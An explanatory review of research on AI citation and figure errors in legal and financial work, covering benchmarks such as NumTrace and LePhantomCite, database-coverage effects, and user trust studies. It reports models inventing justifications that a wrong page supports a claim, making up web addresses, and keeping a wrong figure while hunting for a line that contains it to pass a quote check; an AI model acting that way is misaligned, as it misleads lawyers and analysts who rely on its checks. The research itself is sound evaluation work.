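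Zhang and colleagues found that some models tried to open web pages at addresses they had recalled or made up instead of finding them through a search. This is a financial counterpart to inventing a case citation. Of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open, 26.7% were on sites that had not appeared in its earlier searches. These attempts failed more often than others, partly because some of the addresses did not exist. Taking a figure from the wrong column produces no error message, unlike trying to open an invented address.

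### Right number, wrong account

The most direct recent test of whether models connect figures to the right sources is *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave 540 questions to three current models, which had to search a fixed collection of filings and cite what they used. They then checked whether each number's digits and arithmetic matched the source, whether the number referred to the company, concept, period and unit claimed, and whether the cited passage supported both the number and those details.

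| Model | Digits match | Meaning matches | Citation supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% |

Zhu and colleagues call a number that passes the first check but fails the second "right number, wrong account". These errors made up 68% to 82% of failing claims, depending on the model. For example, when asked how many shares of the game company Take-Two the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

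Such errors affected 1.8% of Claude's claims and 0.7% of GPT's on ordinary financial statements, but 18.2% and 17.3% on Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings. When a question asked for a group's combined holding, fewer than half of each model's numbers had the right meaning.

A value can match the digits in a Form 13F and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000, because filings before January 3, 2023 give values in thousands of dollars and later ones give them in dollars. Some amendments replace the original list of holdings, but others only add to it. A rule such as FinGround's, which prefers the most recent filing when two conflict, would wrongly discard the original holdings if it treated an added list as a replacement.

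The overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking of the models, partly because the exact rates depend heavily on the scoring software. Fixing the software's bugs raised Claude's score for meaning from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst then checked a sample by hand and found that 88.0% of the three models' numbers had the right meaning, slightly below the software's 90.6%. Claude and GPT also declined to provide about 17% of the figures requested, and the software could not score every claim they made.

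### What a quotation can't prove

Figures are easier to check when the model has to quote its source. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models for figures from three pages of a filing, along with the page number and the exact words containing each figure. Software then checked whether the quotation was on the page and contained the number. The models can each run on one consumer graphics card, so a firm could use them without sending documents to an outside company.

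The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the right figure with acceptable evidence for 82.7% of answerable questions. Across all ten models, 944 wrong answers passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the correct line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item.

In one case, Qwen was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the right line, which contained four numbers, but chose −2,874 instead of the correct figure next to it, 3,145. The quotation was genuine but omitted the column headings that would have exposed the mistake.

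Letting the models try again after a failed check improved accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check. For some models it increased that number, because a model could keep its wrong figure and look for a line that contained it. Nandula suggests requiring the quotation to include the column heading and the statement of units. This suits the kinds of errors found, but the study did not test it. An AI assistant did the quality control on the questions, and the author did not verify the full sample.

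Figures can also be checked against the machine-readable tags that companies attach to many numbers in their SEC filings. These tags, in a format called XBRL, give each number's accounting concept, company, period and unit. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a checker that compares answers with the tags and with the relationships between the tagged figures. In a test on 67 answers to FinanceBench questions, 22 of which were wrong, the checker accepted 33 answers, including four wrong ones. It rejected 17, including six correct ones, and declined to judge the rest. A language model used as a judge rejected 22 correct answers. Tags are less useful for questions that call for interpretation, and they do not cover every table. The holdings and executive pay tables in *NumTrace*, for instance, lack the XBRL tags that financial statements have.

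A checker also works better if it doesn't rely on the evidence that misled the model. In a controlled experiment reported in *FinVeriQA* (2026), several AI agents shared the same wrong number. Checking against their shared evidence caught 35% of the errors, while checking against an independent source caught 77%. With a reasoning model, the figures were 68% and 90%. The researchers describe this as an upper bound, so the benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller. For the gross margin, an independent check would mean taking revenue and cost from the company's tagged data instead of rereading the passage the model used.

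## Can software catch false citations?

Software can find nearly all invented cases by looking up each reference in a database of court decisions. It is worse at detecting when a real case does not support a claim, and it wrongly flags many genuine citations. In the most detailed independent test, the system that caught the most errors found 84% of them, but about three in five of its flags were wrong.

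### Five checks

A full check of a legal citation has five steps, and the later ones generally need more information.

| Step | What the checker needs | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference | A database of citations | Non-existent citation |
| Match the name | Case names from the same database | Mismatched case name |
| Find the quotation | The full opinion, with page numbers | Misquote or wrong pincite |
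| Read the passage against the claim | The full opinion and a reader | Misrepresented source |
| Confirm that the case is still good law | A record of later decisions | Overruled authority |

Liu and colleagues published a log of GPT-5 working through most of these steps as an agent, meaning it could run searches and choose what to do next. It was checking a genuine citation, in which a brief quoted the phrase "swallow the final judgment rule" from "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09".

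GPT-5 first used CourtListener's lookup service. The service finds the case citations in up to about 50 pages of text and searches for them among 18.1 million stored citations, according to *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, a guide from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. Each citation can have one match, several or none. For example, "1 H. 150" matches both an Ohio case and a Hawaii case. The service does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id.", which refers back to the previous citation.

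A search for "130 S. Ct. 608" found nothing, because *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* begins on page 599. GPT-5 tried page 599 and found the case. A cruder program might have reported the citation as false.

GPT-5 then opened the opinion and found the quoted phrase, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. A web search near the end of the model's 30 steps did not show whether the cited page was correct, so GPT-5 left it unconfirmed rather than calling it wrong.

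An ordinary text search is enough to find a quotation, as long as the search allows for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes. But a person or a language model has to read the passage to decide whether it supports a claim.

The last step needs a record of how later courts treated the decision, which CourtListener lacks. Free Law Project (2025) designed an experiment to test whether AI can recognize when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. The test set had about 1,000 opinions, 149 of them overruled. That share is far higher than in case law generally, so a model could do well on the test and still raise many false alarms in practice. The test also leaves out other ways a case can lose its force, such as a legislature changing the statute the case interpreted.

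### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to measure how well AI performs the first four checks. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 texts are older language models' rechecked answers about case holdings from *Large Legal Fictions*.

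The researchers tested five models as agents on 390 of the texts. Each agent had 30 steps per text and could look up citations, open and search opinions, and search the web. It kept a written record of which items were correct, false or still undecided. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with similar tools.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
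| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B agent | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B agent | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

At these rates, the GPT-5 agent would catch 84 errors in a set of texts containing 100, and raise about 122 false flags. Claude Code would catch 63 and raise about 20 false flags. A lawyer about to sign a brief might accept about 100 more false flags to catch another 21 or 22 errors, since one missed error can lead to a sanction, but a court clerk screening hundreds of filings probably would not.

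Four of the six systems with search tools caught more than 90% of the invented cases, but Qwen3-8B caught only 58%. Even the better agents differed widely on other errors. The table gives recall for the three agents that caught the most errors overall.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
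| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Four of the five agents, including GPT-5, did worst on pincites. Qwen3.6-27B was the exception, by only two percentage points. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that misrepresentation is the hardest type to detect "across all systems".

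Misrepresentation may still be harder to detect in real filings than these scores suggest. About three-fifths of the misrepresentations in LePhantomCite are holdings that older models got wrong when given little more than a citation. A current model drafting a brief has the facts and arguments to work from, so its mistakes are likely to be more plausible.

Many of GPT-5's misses had little to do with reading legal text. In 37% of them, the agent ran out of steps before it had verified the citation. Another 31% came from problems such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. The agent also wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in about 40% of the texts. These problems would probably get worse with whole briefs, because the typical benchmark text had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

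The agent also found more than ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs. For example, one lawyer had written "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". Software can therefore also help with typing errors in briefs written without AI.

### Reading the right page

Liu and colleagues blame the poor pincite results on missing page numbers. About 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But when Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a claim and the text of the cited page, they still often failed to notice that the page was wrong.

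Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, altered some of them, and tested whether 14 model configurations could catch the errors. They caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma substituted an unrelated case, and 74% to 93% when the substitute was another case cited in the same opinion. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

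In one example, a court had quoted a decision about the Trump Taj Mahal casino for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, with the invented explanation that the page explicitly made the point about context. It gave similar invented explanations for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads such an explanation instead of the page could become more confident in a bad citation than before the check.

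Most of the citations with changed page numbers included a quotation. In 92% of the quoted citations that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a plain text search would have caught the error. Developers should probably run that search first and use a language model only for the remaining citations.

Verma instead tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows the results for briefs.

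| Model | Wrong pages caught | Genuine citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Genuine citations flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% | 89.2% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50.8% | 89.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 77.3% | 7.1% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made models more skeptical overall, not more selective. That describes GPT-4o well, but the prompt was worth using for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 23 percentage points more errors with it and flagged fewer than two points more genuine citations.

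These results probably understate the models' ability slightly. Three legal analysts who labeled a sample disagreed with Verma's labels 12% to 16% of the time, so some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim by chance. A wrong page number is also a milder error than a false statement of law, because the right passage is usually elsewhere in the same case.

### Genuine citations that the database lacks

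A failed lookup does not prove that a citation is false. The LePhantomCite test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, many of them Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Claude Code.

GPT-5 did better partly because it kept searching. It confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided. One of those it confirmed was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, which it found quoted in a document from another federal case. Such a quotation is reasonable evidence, but weaker than the opinion itself, because fake citations also get copied from one document to another.

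Claude Code searched for the content of the missing opinions instead. This can show that a case exists, but not that the Westlaw number belongs to it, so a brief that cites a real case with the wrong Westlaw number might pass.

Coverage is improving. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) announced the lookup service with nearly ten million citations, a little over half the current total. The number of decisions may not have grown as fast, because one decision can have several citations. *Mohawk*, for instance, is also cited as 558 U.S. 100.

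Gaps in a database can also inflate published hallucination rates. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* describes a test in which four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. The test counted a statute citation as real if it appeared in a database of citations taken from Ukrainian court decisions. With about 470,000 records in the database, 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed hallucinated. A version built ten weeks later had 331 million records, and the rate for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

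A simulation suggests that coverage caused the drop. If a database keeps each record with probability p, a statute article that appears in k records has this chance of remaining in the database:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The small database had roughly 0.15% as many records as the large one. At that rate, an article with 5,000 records in the large database is almost certain to appear in the small one, but an article with 100 records has only about a 14% chance. So a model that cites a less common article is likely to look as if it made the article up. Thinning the large database at that rate reproduced the small one's scores to within about two percentage points on average.

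A separate registry of legislation showed that the small database was less trustworthy. The database had wrongly flagged 54 different citations from a fifth system, all of which referred to real statute articles. An earlier version of the paper treated these false alarms as a sign of useful caution, but the new version rejects that interpretation.

The large database flagged only four citations in the full set. Two were clearly invented, including article 393 of a housing code that ends at article 193. The third was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. The fourth may have been a repealed article, but there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

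Neither database produced a reliable ranking of the four models, because the differences between the models were too small to detect with 100 questions. A vendor's hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which database the vendor used and how complete it was.

### How many flags are right?

The share of flags that are right depends on how many of the citations are false. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 5% are false. The checker catches 84% of the false ones, about the same as the GPT-5 agent, and wrongly flags an assumed 5% of the genuine ones.

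False citations flagged: 50 × 0.84 = 42

Genuine citations flagged: 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

Share of flags that are right: 42 / (42 + 47.5) = 47%

Now suppose only 1% of the citations are false:

False citations flagged: 10 × 0.84 = 8.4

Genuine citations flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Share of flags that are right: 8.4 / (8.4 + 49.5) = 14.5%

The checker is as good as before, but about six out of seven flags are now wrong because there are fewer false citations to find. As drafting tools improve, an unchanged checker's flags will become less reliable.

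Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags more than catching more false citations would. If 1% of citations are false, a checker that caught all of them, with its false-alarm rate unchanged, would still be right in only 17% of its flags. A checker that caught 84% of them but wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine citations would be right in 46%.

The assumed 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for a checker that reads the cited page. In Verma's test on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of the wrong pages but also flagged 11.9% of the genuine citations. If 5% of citations had the wrong page, only about 27% of its flags would be right. Precision in everyday use would probably also be lower than LePhantomCite's figures, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error.

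A pass is more informative than a fail. In the example where 5% of citations are false, about 910 citations pass and eight of those are false, so a passing citation has a 0.9% chance of being false, down from 5%. That may still be too high for a whole brief. If a brief has 40 citations and the lawyer fixes every false one the checker flags, there is about a 27% chance that at least one false citation remains.

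### Checkers for lawyers

Black's ABA Journal column, *Fighting Hallucinations*, lists seven citation checkers for lawyers. Some, such as CaseRead and CiteSentinel, look for invented cases. BriefCatch RealityCheck is supposed to find misquotes, wrong holdings and subtle misstatements of real cases, and Benchly scores how well a case fits the text around it. Black gives no error rates for these tools.

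Clearbrief's product gives the partner who signs a brief a record showing that the software has verified every legal and factual citation, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches Cite Check Report* (2025). The record could prove that someone ran a check, but its value as evidence of accuracy depends on how often the software is right. Thomson Reuters promotes Deep Research Verify, a feature that checks whether Westlaw authorities support a claim. Lawyers need the most help with this kind of check, which is also one of the hardest to automate.

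A journalist's trial of LawDroid CiteCheck AI gives some independent evidence that software can catch false citations, though it covers only two filings. The product extracts citations with an OpenAI model, looks them up in CourtListener and requires the case names to be at least 80% similar. Bob Ambrogi describes the trial in LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI, a fail-safe against AI citation hallucinations* (2025). He uploaded the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, and the software identified all the fake cases in about 50 seconds. It also caught the fake citations he had added to one of his own old briefs.

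But the software marked several genuine citations in that brief as invalid. Some had only a Westlaw number, and the software showed the same message for these as for the fakes. In another citation, Ambrogi had shortened "United States Department of Justice" to "U.S. Dep't of Justice", so the names were only 71.7% similar. Ambrogi was happy to have the false alarms as a reminder to look again.

The steps LawNext describes do not include reading the opinion, so the software would probably not flag a real case cited for a false rule, like *Perconti* in the Delaware brief. LawDroid's chief executive made a similar mistake when promoting the product by saying that Stanford research shows legal AI tools and leading models may fabricate citations up to 88% of the time. The 88% was Llama 2's rate in *Large Legal Fictions*, which did not test legal tools.

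Lawyers can also ask a general-purpose assistant to check citations. In *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, O'Diah (2026) announced a free connection that lets Claude and other agents search the database, and promised that verifying citations would be "no problem". In the LePhantomCite test, Claude Code used a similar connection and missed 37% of the errors. About a fifth of its requests to CourtListener failed because it guessed the commands instead of looking them up. Those failed requests should be easier to fix than a misunderstanding of a court opinion.

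A vendor's assurances may not protect a lawyer who files false citations. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a lawyer who defended false citations by quoting LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" marketing for Lexis+ AI. The court fined the lawyer $3,500. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, now requires a person to review every filing that uses AI, so filers there cannot rely on software alone.

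### Checkers for courts

Los Angeles County courts have been testing software for judges from a company called Learned Hand. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), its "Deep Verify" feature compares every sentence of a generated order with the cited sources. The founder says that court systems in ten states use the software, including the Michigan Supreme Court. That shows demand for the product, but not how many errors it catches.

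Others screen what the parties file. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* offers to check every cited case and statute and to look for signs of AI-written text. The company says a person should review anything the software flags. Courts would benefit from keeping the two results separate, because an AI-assisted brief may have perfect citations, and lawyers can also misquote cases without using AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing, so that litigants can fix errors before a judge sees them. This would help self-represented people most, provided the court treated a flag as a reason to recheck the citation, not as grounds for rejecting the document. With today's free databases, automatic rejection would turn people away for citing a genuine case by its Westlaw number. The researchers also propose that public agencies use LePhantomCite to test products before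 buying them. Agencies should add complete briefs with few or no errors to these tests, to estimate how many false flags their clerks would have to investigate.

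## Do citations make people rely on AI answers more wisely?

Experiments have found that citations can help readers check an AI answer, but can also lead them to think they don't need to check it. Citations usually raise people's trust in an answer, sometimes even when the citations are bad, and most people open few of them. Accurate sources help people reject wrong answers, but only modestly. In the experiment that measured this most directly, participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources.

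### When a link does more harm than good

Suppose 100 people read a wrong answer with no citation, and 30 of them reject it. The developer then adds a link to an accurate source. Ten people open it, and eight of them reject the answer. At the original 30% rate, only three of those ten would have rejected it without the link, so the link leads five more of them to reject it.

The other 90 see the link but don't open it. Without the link, 27 of them would have rejected the answer. If the link leads more than five of those 27 to accept it, the link does more harm than good. If 25 people opened the link instead of ten, the gain would be 12 or 13, and the link would have to mislead about that many of the others to cancel it out.

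These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a citation's effect depends on the source's accuracy, how many people open it, and how everyone else reacts to seeing it cited.

### Trust in irrelevant and invented sources

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on any subject. Each participant got answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were small numerals that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over them. The addresses came from a Google search based on the answer for some participants, while others saw addresses taken from earlier participants' questions and unrelated to the answer.

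On a scale of 1 to 10, the average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant, so the extra citations added little or nothing to trust.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence for this is weak. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Answers with random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points above uncited answers. When the researchers compared uncited answers with answers whose random citations participants had checked, they found no significant difference. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

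A larger experiment gives better evidence that bad citations can raise trust as much as good ones. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) used a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and Google AI Overviews' answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Participants trusted an answer more, and were more willing to share it, when it had reference links. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education. Participants were still somewhat skeptical of AI, and trusted the same text less when they believed that AI had produced it.

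Source labels had a much weaker effect in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each participant a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with source icons, some with a confidence indicator, and some with neither. The differences in trust were small, and the indicators often did no better than showing nothing. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared.

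Participants were also poor at spotting errors. They rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended five times the drug's usual starting dose. The source icons couldn't help them because they saw the answers as screenshots and couldn't open the links.

### How often people look at the sources

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Doing so showed them only a web address. Participants shown five citations were more likely to do this at least once than those shown one, perhaps partly because a moving mouse is more likely to cross one of five citation numbers than a single one.

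People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the idea that trust means not feeling a need to monitor someone. But the experiment can't show whether checking lowered people's trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

Surprisingly, participants who checked a random, irrelevant citation did not rate later answers significantly lower. They seem to have evaluated each answer separately, unlike a judge who finds a false citation in a brief and then doubts the rest.

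Click rates on real chatbots are low too. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Although the students were evaluating accuracy, hover and click rates were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers. But 12 students are too few to rank the systems, and mouse tracking misses readers who notice a source's name without moving the mouse to it.

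People may also check an answer without using its citations. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The chatbot's answers included working links, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never did. Only about 1% of the pages visited were links from the chatbot's answers. Most people who checked apparently ran their own search, which was easy because each question had a "Web Search" button. In a separate survey of 1,000 US AI users, Warren and colleagues also found that looking for more information online was the most common way to verify an answer, ahead of reviewing the chatbot's sources.

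A low click rate therefore doesn't prove that people accept answers blindly, but it suggests that developers can't count on people using links to check answers. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues probably checked more often than people normally do, because they earned a small bonus for right answers and had agreed to install tracking software.

### Accurate sources and wrong answers

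Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both whether people used an AI's answers and what they thought of them. The 308 US participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. They were not told how accurate it was.

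The researchers registered their plan in advance and varied whether each response had an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations were the supporting details that chatbots normally give, such as population figures. The table shows the two rates that make up appropriate reliance.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
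| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently, and that difference was statistically significant, but the increase in acceptance of right answers was not significant by itself.

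The benefit is smaller for a normal chatbot, which nearly always explains its answers. Adding sources to an explained answer raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 17.2% to 23.1%. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

When wrong answers came with sources, the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate but did not support the answer, as when a brief misrepresents a real case. A reader could often discover this by checking one fact on one page, which is usually much easier than checking a court opinion.

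Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and participants opened at least one in only about 26% of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, so doing so evidently helped less than one might hope. They also spent about twice as long on the task. These comparisons are only suggestive because participants chose whether to open the sources.

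Kim and colleagues used unusually hard questions, taking the facts from children's trivia books and keeping only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. People found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones even without explanations or sources. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Choosing between caution and acceptance

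Whether sources work better with or without an explanation depends partly on how often the AI is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and people behave as they did with Theta:

| What comes with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 24 | 7 |
| Explanation and sources | 18 | 8 |

The explanation saves six right answers but leads to one more wrong one. That is a good trade for trivia, but it may be a bad one for a court filing, where missing an error is far worse than doing an extra search. In practice, people would probably also adjust to a more accurate system, and might check less.

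An explanation that contradicts itself can help a reader notice that the answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. Software that points out contradictions could still be useful, especially in financial answers, where conflicting numbers may be several pages apart.

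### Passages, whole documents and AI explanations

A reader who opens the source still has to find the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested three ways to help. Their 162 participants each judged 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three science articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

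One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw an AI-written explanation instead. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Those averages hide a large difference in reliance. The participants accepted 71.5% of answers with the article, 64.7% with the passages and 86.5% with the explanation. Since 70% of the answers were right, the two sets of figures are enough to estimate how often each group caught an error. If *a* is the share of right answers accepted and *r* is the share of wrong answers rejected, then:

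accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*r*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *r*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

*r* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 40%.

| Help given | Average time for a correct judgment | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 74% |
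| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 40% |

The explanation group was the fastest but missed about three in five errors. The passage group was faster than the full-article group and caught at least as many errors, but it also rejected more correct answers. For legal work, rejecting a correct answer is probably a better mistake than missing an error.

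Participants who saw explanations did not report trusting them more than the other groups trusted the articles or passages, but they reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. So an explanation can make another system's output seem reliable without seeming especially reliable itself.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes objected anyway. A real checker that looked for errors might do better. The model in the experiment was more like a drafting tool that justifies its own output, or the models in Verma's test that invented reasons why a wrong page supported a claim.

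Irons and colleagues also excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the help, so their results show what happens once people look at the evidence but don't measure how many would look at it in ordinary use.

### Answers that combine several facts

Passages worked well when the answer was a single fact, such as where a study took place, but less well when it summarized or listed several things, such as all the threats to an animal. On questions of the second kind, participants with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. They also scored higher than those with passages, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

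A passage can leave out what the reader needs. The search in this experiment picked three paragraphs that shared words with the answer, and these may not cover an answer that lists items from across the whole article. The group given passages accepted fewer of these list answers than the group given the full article. Irons and colleagues tentatively suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when they couldn't fully confirm it.

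Legal and financial answers often combine material from several sources. A statement that most states follow a certain rule needs a source for each state, and no short passage can prove it. A growth rate may need figures from two filings. Context can also be lost within a single source. If a cited passage ends before the court rejects an argument, its wording can match the claim, and the reader may be less likely to read on than someone who had opened the whole opinion.

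### The person and the tone

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether someone checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to look at other sources. Whether the chatbot was right had no significant effect on whether people looked.

Roughly half the participants got a warm version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not change how often people checked. But when the chatbot was wrong, the estimated odds of people choosing its answer roughly doubled if it was warm. That result was only just significant (p = 0.03), and the effect across all answers was not significant. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

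Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy. This is possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate either, partly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results. A quick search could therefore seem to confirm the error. One question was which global investment firm had recently committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. No firm had, but reports of similar investments made the chatbot's wrong answer, BlackRock, look reasonable. An analyst who checks an AI answer against a news story about a different deal could make the same mistake.

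People who consulted other AI tools did better, but participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used such tools more than usual. People who seek a second opinion from AI may already be better at this kind of task.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments gave people different kinds of sources and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | Sources | Main outcome |
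|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant or random web addresses | Trust |
| Li and Aral | Valid links, or broken and invented ones | Trust and willingness to share |
| Warren and colleagues | Icons in a screenshot | Trust and perceived accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | Real and mostly accurate web pages | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Irons and colleagues | The article, or passages from it | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
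| Yazan and colleagues | Working links, plus the open web | Agreement and accuracy |

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources made participants more confident in their final answers but less likely to accept Theta's answer. Sources might therefore have seemed persuasive if researchers had measured only confidence, or protective if they had measured only acceptance.

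Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recommend separately measuring whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether they use the answer. Nearly all of the 18 studies they list measure use, but few directly measure suspicion or checking. So if people accept fewer wrong answers after seeing sources, researchers often can't tell whether those people read the sources or just became more careful.

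The quality of the sources matters too. Readers could use Kim and colleagues' sources to find an error, but Li and Aral's links were invented and could only fail to open or fail to support the answer. Both findings can be true, since links may reassure people who don't open them, while accurate sources help some of those who do.

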